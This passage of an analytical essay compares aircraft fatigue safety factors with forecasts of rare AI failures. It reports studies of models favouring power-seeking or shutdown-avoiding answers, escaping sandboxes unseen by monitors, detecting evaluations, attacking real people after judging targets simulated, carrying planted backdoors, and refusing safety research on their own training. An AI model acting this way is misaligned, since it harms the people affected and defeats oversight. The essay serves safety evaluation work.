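To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. For four Anthropic models, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts from a lognormal distribution fitted to all the test results, which depends mainly on typical queries rather than the riskiest ones.

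The line's predictions were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, and the lognormal's by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tended somewhat towards overestimates, which are less dangerous. The line's average error also fell with more data, from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the lognormal's hardly changed.

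Some forecasts missed by far more than the average. The line came within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

Forecasts of misaligned actions were much more accurate. In these tests a model answered multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Each query was a different set of background instructions, and there were 100,000 in all. The line's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, or about 15%, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the average error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the lognormal. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to a small set of artificial questions may not reflect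 how a model behaves in more open situations.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the size of the probabilities. An error of 0.1 in the score changes −log p by about 10%, which is two powers of ten for an output with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ but 0.1 powers of ten for one with a probability of 0.1. The exact sentences in the dangerous-information test had very low probabilities. When there are two possible answers, even the less likely one can have a sizeable chance. In a smaller test that counted any useful answer instead of one exact sentence, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some query would succeed more often than not.

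All these forecasts rely on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool. In real use, people who want a harmful answer change their wording when the first attempt fails, and new users bring new kinds of request. The tests also extrapolate by less than a factor of a thousand, while a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion needs to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues describe that as only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. The Paris line looked just as easy to extend until Lindner measured slower crack growth and found the threshold.

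### Tests by other researchers

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word in eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

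Jones and colleagues had found the opposite bias, and Schwarzer and Niekum explain how both can occur. Chance alone tends to make the forecast too high. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,001 level, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample, with a geometric mean of about one in 1,780. The discrepancy is only about 5% for the tenth highest score, so the fitted scores climb too fast as queries get rarer. A different rule for placing the points can remove this bias, but not the noise.

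The shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. It is too low if the riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line, or if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If the test set contains none, the line is fitted only to the ordinary attacks. This error can occur even when both sets are drawn from the same distribution, and it gets worse when they are not. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt, the squared error more than quadrupled.

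Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecast more accurate, much as a steelmaker might control the quality of a metal to reduce its scatter. In the password experiment, this training cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks much less likely. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error about threefold. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may improve on the chosen measure of risk without becoming safer.

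Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a related forecast in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They reliably predicted the worst-query risk among 70% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests by using the other 30%. But the predicted part was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. The set also consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. The test therefore can't show how much error would result if the sample lacked a kind of query.

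These comparisons also depend on how researchers score the forecasts. If they average the error in powers of ten, an estimate ten times too low counts the same as one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when a method estimates a probability of exactly zero.

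### A comparison with real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared a failure fit with what a released model went on to do. Their company, OpenAI, keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line on log-log axes:

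log(rate in real use) = α · log(failure rate on the difficult prompts) + β

They found α and β from the earlier models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and used the line to predict how often GPT-5.4 would produce such content in real use.

Three points are very few for fitting a line. For sexual content, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate of the three earlier models on the difficult prompts, 3.9%, but the highest in real use, 89 per 100,000 responses. A line through the three published pairs has an exponent of about −1, which implies that models that do worse on the test do better in use. It predicts about 54 failures per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 110. For extremist content, all three earlier models had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts, so there was no trend to fit.

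Williams and colleagues used the fitted lines as a baseline for a method that needs no power law. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. This simulation came closer to the real failure rate than the fitted lines did in six of the nine categories. They do not treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcome. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

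A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation over all 20 categories. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst miss was a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. De Havilland's test of the Comet went wrong in a similar way, because the test cabin differed from the cabins that flew.

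The real rates also change over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, possibly in part because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. A fit to test results cannot predict such changes.

A neural network may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that has no counterpart in metals. The test results would then come from a different distribution than real use, even if the queries were worded realistically. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

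Simulation can't replace extrapolation for the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A forecast like that of Jones and colleagues would be most useful for such failures, but none of these studies compares such a forecast with failure rates in real use.

### The effort needed to correct a failure

Other researchers relate failures to the size of a model instead of the number of queries. An early example concerns reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers use these predicted ratings to train language models, but a language model trained too hard on them gets higher predicted ratings while its answers get worse. According to Canale's review *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that this over-optimisation follows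 smooth curves that depend on the size of the reward model. They used a synthetic reward model in place of people's true judgement. The size of the language model seemed to matter little, but they tried only two sizes. Later work on methods that train directly on people's preferences found less over-optimisation in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. Two sizes cannot establish a power law, and most of the comparisons in Canale's review use two to five sizes.

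Canale instead measures how much corrective training a model of size N needs to bring a particular failure down to a fixed target:

B(N) = a·N^α

If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale preregistered the studies, publishing the methods and the rule for judging the results before looking at the outcomes.

The first study reanalysed published data on classifiers, in this case networks that sort messages into spam and ordinary mail. An attacker adds characters to a message to make the classifier mislabel it, and the defender trains the classifier on examples of such attacks. The study measured how much computing power the defender uses before the attacks succeed no more than 10% of the time. Over eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, this amount grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the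 exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing power for this training.

This fit did well on some checks that failure fits usually lack. When Canale left out the largest size, the fit to the others predicted its cost within the stated margin of error. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. But the training schedule changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which may have inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes shared one schedule, and fitting them alone gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the defender trained against a weaker kind of attack, no model of any size reached the target. The exponent therefore depends on the training method as well as the failure, much as the Paris exponent depends on the conditions as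 well as the alloy.

For the second study, Canale gave the same corrective training to models from the Qwen2.5 family. Most of the tests used seven sizes with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the tests of a hidden behaviour used five sizes up to 14 billion. That behaviour was a fixed, hostile reply that Canale had planted in the models and that only a secret trigger sets off. The intervals are wide enough to cover all the analyses at once with 95% confidence:

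| Failure corrected | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated preferences for power, survival or wealth | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Hidden behaviour, trigger known to the defender | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | No estimate | |

Only the first two exponents are clearly below 1. The last row is blank because 4,096 training examples failed to remove the hidden behaviour at four of the five sizes. The result for agreement with the user, usually called sycophancy, is undetermined and was sensitive to a single run. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the smaller models had, which suggested that effort rises steeply with size, but two further runs at 72 billion needed no more than the next sizes down.

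The result for false answers depends on how Canale defined the target. The target was a rate of 10%. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had little to correct. When the target was instead half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and became undetermined. Canale repeated the tests of false answers and stated preferences on the Qwen3 family. Both exponents were again below 1, but the one for preferences depended on the smallest model.

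### Why fits to small models can come out low

Canale also proves that a line fitted to small models will underestimate the effort for large ones if the total is a sum of several power laws:

B(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

On log-log axes, the slope s of this curve at any size is the average of the exponents, with each exponent weighted by the share w of the total that its term contributes. The slope of an S-N curve is a similar average when crack initiation and growth have different exponents. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents take up more of the total, so the average rises. Each share changes at the rate wᵢ(αᵢ − s) per unit of ln N, which gives

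ds/d(ln N) = Σ wᵢ(αᵢ − s)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the curve always bends upwards unless all the exponents are equal. The slope of a line fitted by least squares is an average of the slopes within the measured range, so it can't exceed the slope at the top of that range. The true curve lies above the fitted line for every model larger than those measured.

If the cost of correcting a model is 99·x^0.5 + x^1.2, where x is the model's size relative to the smallest one measured, then the costs at x = 1, 10 and 100 are 100, 329 and 1,241. A power law with an exponent of 0.55 fits all three within 5% and predicts a cost of about 15,000 at x = 10,000. The true cost there is about 73,000, and the local exponent has reached 1.1. A developer who trusted the fit would conclude that the cost of correction relative to model size keeps falling as models grow, when it rises for the largest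 models.

The proof requires positive terms with fixed exponents. If one kind of failure levels off or disappears in large models, a fit to small models can overestimate instead. Canale's measurements are consistent with an upward bend. The exponent for stated preferences is 0.48 over the whole range but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit gives 0.99 for the largest model, with a wide margin of error.

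The same mathematics applies to forecasts of rare behaviours. If there are several kinds of queries, and each kind has a straight-line tail with its own slope, the combined tail bends so that a forecast from the ten highest scores is too low.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A failure rate doesn't reveal whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

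error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence".

Suppose a model writes a program many times and a fraction p of the attempts pass a test. The error is then 1 − p, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence equals p. It is 0 if every attempt fails and 0.9 if one in ten fails. A model can therefore become less coherent in this sense while failing less often.

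Hägele and colleagues tested several leading models of 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less consistent their failures were. The pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the extra time that hard questions take does not fully explain it.

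Model size had no such regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial task where small networks imitated a procedure for minimizing a function, variance made up a larger share of the error as the networks grew. Because the effects go in both directions, no single exponent can predict how a larger model's failures will change.

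Even the effect of longer reasoning is not yet a law that a developer could use. When Hägele and colleagues instructed models to reason for longer, failures in most of them became slightly more consistent, whereas failures became less consistent when models reasoned for longer by themselves. Under the Paris law, by contrast, a given ΔK should produce the same crack growth whether it comes from a long crack or a heavy load. The researchers did not test any mechanism, but they suggest that random errors build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, and that larger reasoning budgets may leave a model more room to correct itself.

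### A failure law derived from the data

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) use a measurement of the text to predict the power-law exponent for one failure, the tendency of long generated texts to become incoherent. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those it has already written, so an odd choice makes further odd choices more likely.

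A language model's calibration error can be measured as the difference between its loss on human text and its entropy, the average negative log probability of the tokens it generates itself. The two would be equal in a well-calibrated model, but in practice the entropy rises above the loss as a text gets longer.

Their explanation starts from rare tokens. Suppose that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), and that the model goes astray whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. In a training text of m tokens, those seen about once have frequencies near 1/m, so their ranks are near m^(1/α). There are roughly that many of them, and their share of the text is

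m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

The simple model of loss in the previous section has the same exponent, because in both cases more text always adds more things that are too rare to learn well. Cutting the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much text when α = 1.5 (an exponent of −0.33), and ten billion times as much when α = 1.11 (an exponent of −0.10).

Cao and colleagues checked the theory on four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They estimated α by counting words in three collections of text, then measured how the calibration error changed with model size:

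| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Solutions to programming problems | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The theory correctly predicts that the calibration error falls much faster for programs than for prose, and none of the prediction's constants were fitted to that error. Among the failure fits described here, this is the only one whose exponent was predicted from a separate measurement. But the theory doesn't explain the similar results on Wikipedia articles and stories, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three collections of text are a small sample. The formula also requires α to be above 1, a condition the Wikipedia articles don't meet.

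The test also varied the number of parameters instead of the amount of training text, which the theory is about. Parameter count can stand in for the amount of text only if developers increase both together, but in Pythia, one of the two older families, the developers trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens.

The fits describe models before the extra training that turns them into assistants. That training lowers the entropy but raises the loss, and in the largest models the entropy falls below the loss. So the fitted exponents do not apply to the assistants that most people use.

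## Could a safety factor be put on a forecast of neural network failures?

Aircraft engineers divide a tested fatigue life by a scatter factor. A developer who knows how far off failure forecasts usually are could multiply the forecast probability of a failure by a similar factor, and release the model only if the result was still acceptable.

The arithmetic is easy to copy, but it works for aircraft because of several facts about metal parts. Engineers can measure how much life varies among similar parts, and new parts vary about as much as earlier ones did. If the permitted life is too short, they can lengthen it considerably by lowering the stress slightly. Cracks usually grow over many flights before anything breaks, so an inspector may find one in time even if the forecast was wrong. A wing on a test rig also cracks just as it would in flight under the same loads. Neural networks meet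 some of these conditions much better than others.

### How large would the factor be?

Jones and colleagues measured the errors in their forecasts, so a trial calculation is possible. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's chance of producing one exact dangerous sentence missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A scatter factor uses the standard deviation of the errors, which is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times their average size if they follow a bell curve centred on zero. That gives a standard deviation of 2.13 powers of ten. Three standard deviations are then 6.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2.5 million.

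Multiplying by that factor of 2.5 million turns a forecast of one in a million into 2.5, which is not a possible probability. The result is informative only if the forecast is below one in 2.5 million. Some forecasts are that low, and a sentence with a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ would still have an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. But that bound covers only one exact sentence, and a model can give the same instructions in many other words.

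Other forecasts by Jones and colleagues missed by less. The same calculation gives these factors:

| What they forecast | Average error (powers of ten) | Three-standard-deviation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, one exact dangerous sentence | 1.7 | 2.5 million |
| Share of background instructions that make a misaligned answer the likelier one | 1.05 | 9,000 |
| Share of queries that give a dangerous keyword more than a set probability | 0.80 | 1,000 |
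| Riskiest instructions, misaligned answer not favoured in the test | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Riskiest query, any useful dangerous answer | 0.17 | 4.4 |

The last two factors are close to the 4.96 that the FAA uses after one full-scale test of an aluminium structure. A developer could use them, since a forecast of 10% would become about 50%, but a forecast above 20% would again give a useless bound. The evidence for the factor of 4.4 comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from forecasts for at most 100 times as many queries as were tested. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would be applying it to a forecast for a million times as many.

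The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. With a standard deviation of 2.13, it would put only 36% of forecasts within one power of ten, but 72% came that close. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, most errors were small and a minority were very large. That average covers 36 combinations of test size and deployment size, whose averages run from 1.16 to 2.25. The appendix doesn't show the spread of the errors or break down the 72%.

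For errors like these, three standard deviations no longer correspond to a risk of one in 740. If the shape of the error distribution is unknown, an average miss of 1.7 powers of ten guarantees only that no more than 27% of forecasts miss by over 6.4 powers of ten, since 0.27 × 6.4 is about 1.7. Only the forecasts that were too low are dangerous, and those were about a third of the total, but a developer would still have to see the individual errors before choosing a safety factor. Aircraft engineers are also unsure about the tails of fatigue-life distributions, but for aluminium the choice between their two usual distributions changes the safety factor only about 2.4-fold.

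More testing would remove some of the error. In the keyword forecasts, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets for each setting and averaged the forecasts. This cut the error from 0.80 to 0.38 powers of ten, which would cut the safety factor from 1,000 to about 28. About half of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be drawn. The lognormal method's error fell only from 3.66 to 3.45 powers of ten, because averaging can't correct a curve of the wrong shape. Averaging also required many more queries. The test sets all came from one pool of 100,000 queries and together contained most of it, although the method was meant to forecast the pool's risk from a small sample.

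### Changes from one version to the next

Copies of a neural network are identical, so they have no scatter in the engineer's sense, but different versions of a model can differ widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports tests by the AI company Anthropic in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5.

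The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a factor of 12.6, or 1.1 powers of ten. That is nearly eight times the standard deviation of 0.14 in the log lives of aluminium structures. A fall is safe, but a safety factor must also cover rises. If a developer had taken 3.1% as typical and set the limit at five times that, or about 16%, a later version that behaved like Mythos 5 would have far exceeded it.

A developer could instead collect the errors in forecasts for past releases and derive a safety factor from them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten. If the developer knew that figure exactly, three standard deviations would give a factor of 4. If the developer had estimated it from only ten releases, the usual correction for small samples (Student's t distribution) would raise the factor to about 7 for the same risk. With four releases, the factor would be about 115. OpenAI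 had three earlier models to draw on for its comparison of failure fits with real use, described in the previous section.

Waiting for more releases helps only if the old ones still resemble the new one. Anthropic published its documentation for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks later, on 9 November. The FAA can rely on decades of tests because aluminium structures have changed more slowly.

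Even the direction of the change can depend on the measurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

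These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model may leave its sandbox less often during other work and still be better at leaving unnoticed when someone tells it to. A safety factor based on either trend would be wrong for the other, so a developer would need a separate record of forecast errors for each kind of failure.

### What a test without failures can show

For rare failures, the usual test result is that nothing went wrong. Suppose each query has the same probability p of causing a failure. The chance that n independent queries all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

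p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

so n clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean trials bound it at 0.3%, which over a billion queries would still allow three million failures. A million clean trials would allow 3,000. To bring the upper bound on the expected number of failures in use down to 0.05, a developer would need 60 clean trials for every query the model will later receive.

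Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described a version of this limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If software has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about one half. For a period k times as long, the chance is about 1/(1 + k). By this reasoning, a model that has handled 1,000 queries without failing has about one chance in a thousand of getting through the next million. Their concern was airliner software, for which the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They argued that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could not measurably make up a gap of that size.

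Cheap testing helps most here. A thousand copies of a model, each answering a query every ten seconds, would answer a billion queries in under four months, whereas nobody can test a thousand airframes. A billion trials without a failure would bound the failure rate at three in a billion. Another program would have to judge the answers, but this would lose little accuracy. If the program catches only half of all failures, the bound would only double to six in a billion, and the developer can estimate how many it misses by testing it on known failures.

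Making the trials resemble real use is harder. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research, but confirmed no cases. If a model had gone through 300 such runs without confirmed sabotage, the rule would bound its sabotage rate at 1%, but only for tasks drawn in the same way. UK AISI also reports that two of the models, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused certain safety research tasks, objecting for example to the research direction or to involvement in their own training. A refused task gives a model little opportunity for sabotage, so counting it as a clean trial makes n too large.

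Forecasts from elicitation probabilities can estimate failure rates below 3/n because they use how close each query came to failure. But they rely on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which a test with no failures can't confirm.

### When the model suspects a test

The 3/n rule also requires the model to behave in the test as it would in use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

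Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean runs and the same 96% applies. The rule gives a failure rate of at most 0.03%. But if the model would misbehave only when it had no such suspicion, just 400 of the runs are informative, and the bound rises to 0.75%, 25 times as high. This bound could be too high, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is in one, and a suspicious model may behave no differently. It could also be too low, since a model may suspect a test without writing so. The 400 runs might also be unusual, for instance because their tasks were short.

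Other models have reacted to observers too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. UK AISI reports that, when asked, models can reliably tell alignment tests from harmless real use.

Suspecting a test sometimes makes a model behave worse, so a developer can't assume that every test result is optimistic. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers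 asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. But a safety factor would then have to account for the fact that a model's suspicion of being tested can make a forecast of failures either too high or too low. A developer would need to measure this error for each model by comparing runs that differ only in what the model believes, but nobody can observe those beliefs directly.

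### Loads that people choose

An engineer who finds a safety margin too small can make the part thicker, and even a small drop in stress makes the part last considerably longer. A developer can reduce the number of queries by limiting who may use a model, but the effect is much weaker. If every query carries the same small risk, tripling the expected time to the first failure requires cutting the query rate by two-thirds.

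Filtering the queries is more efficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos is available only to vetted users, while Fable is open to everyone and has stricter classifiers (programs that screen exchanges for dangerous content). Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable, accepting that the classifiers would also block some harmless requests. This margin is the closest counterpart to designing a part for a lower stress, but the card's summary gives no number for it.

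Such a margin has a drawback that users notice, just as extra metal makes an aircraft heavier. Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as before. Both can be true if better classifiers make fewer mistakes. A margin that consists of blocked requests can also shrink because customers dislike it, so its size alone is a poor measure of safety.

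The greater difficulty is that some users choose their queries to cause a failure, whereas the gusts that load an aircraft's wing are unrelated to its weak points. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about 40-fold. That increase would stop many casual attempts, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, and an attacker prepared to spend a week might succeed against either generation. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, queries that were too rare to appear in a test can quickly become common.

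### Failures without a growing crack

Fatigue damage accumulates in a metal part, but a million harmless answers normally don't weaken a model or warn of a bad answer, so an inspector has nothing comparable to measure between queries.

Jones and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which a developer tracks the highest elicitation probability among the queries received so far and uses the fitted line to forecast how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. Like the length of a crack, this maximum can only rise with use, and it might reach one in 10,000 and then one in 1,000 before any harmful answer appears. Updating the forecast with real queries would also reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests.

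A crack that is 2 mm long has to pass through 3 mm to reach 10 mm, and the Paris law gives how fast it grows. Unlike a crack's length, the highest elicitation probability can jump from one in a billion to nearly 1 with one new kind of query. The method would therefore give more warning when users keep sending the same sorts of query than when an attacker has found a new one.

### Could monitoring take the place of inspection?

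There is a good case that neural networks are easier to make safe than wings. Developers can repeat a test millions of times, and a test or repair of one copy applies to all of them. Nobody can follow every grain in an aircraft's skin, but researchers can read every weight in a network, so Simon and colleagues see complexity rather than opacity as the obstacle to understanding networks. Developers can also monitor a model in use. Inspection protects aircraft even when the predicted crack growth rate is wrong by a factor of two, and monitoring might similarly protect against network failures when the forecast is poor.

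Developers have an advantage over airlines because they can search stored records for past failures. After four incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched a large group of past transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but it mainly confirms that the method can find incidents of that kind.

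Those incidents happened because a set-up error had connected the models to the open internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The error resembles the manufacturing defect in the F-111. A safety factor derived from forecast errors in correctly built tests would not have covered it. Monitoring could have caught it, just as an inspection can find a defect that nobody predicted.

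But monitoring has to be quick. In the earlier example of a growing crack, inspectors had about 6,000 flying hours to find it before it became critical. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may do irreversible harm with one command. Searching stored transcripts would be too late to prevent that harm, so a monitor has to check the command before it runs. Blocking every doubtful command would prevent more failures but make the agent less useful, the same trade-off as with the classifiers.

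Inspectors also know the smallest crack they can reliably find, and it stays much the same from one aircraft to the next. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many AI monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and those limits may be changing with newer models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems this way that would take up to about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing it down.

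凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and that UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. That would include some of the most dangerous plans. But the institute sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Engineers can calculate the strength of a cracked part, but developers can't yet calculate how close a network is to giving a harmful answer, even though they can read its weights. Copies of a network are identical, which makes testing efficient but also means they share every weakness, much like rows of rivet holes that crack at the same time. A query that gets a harmful answer from one copy will usually get one from all of them until the developer changes the model or its filters.

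These obstacles are manageable for frequent failures that do little harm. A developer can compare forecasts with real use, learn the size of the errors in months, and correct the model when the margin proves too small. Developers can't do this for failures that help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers can learn about scatter by breaking wings on the ground, where nobody is hurt, but developers have no equally harmless way to observe many catastrophic failures.

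### Buffers in developers' policies

Developers have put numbers on some of their precautions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective" computing power and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. The tests were meant to let developers notice that a model was approaching a dangerous ability before it acquired it. Anthropic relaxed its time limit to six months in 2024 but kept the factor of four.

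These ratios are closer to inspection intervals than to scatter factors. They set how far a developer may scale up between tests, and a safe value depends on how quickly a dangerous ability can appear. Effective computing power takes account of improvements in training methods, which developers judge partly from the scaling of the loss. The buffer therefore has the same weakness as predicting abilities from loss, and a fourfold step may be short enough for one ability but too long for another that appears suddenly. Neither company had a record of many past crossings from which to derive its figure.

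A buffer of this kind also needs an upper limit on what the present model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, tried to find one for Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish a limit. METR still judged, partly from the trend in earlier models and from information supplied by Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That may well be right, but it relies partly on extrapolating a trend, and the buffer is supposed to protect against errors in that kind of estimate.

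Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues mainly in words about the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Two of its central claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that if it has, monitoring and other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. The limitations it lists include that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also records revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

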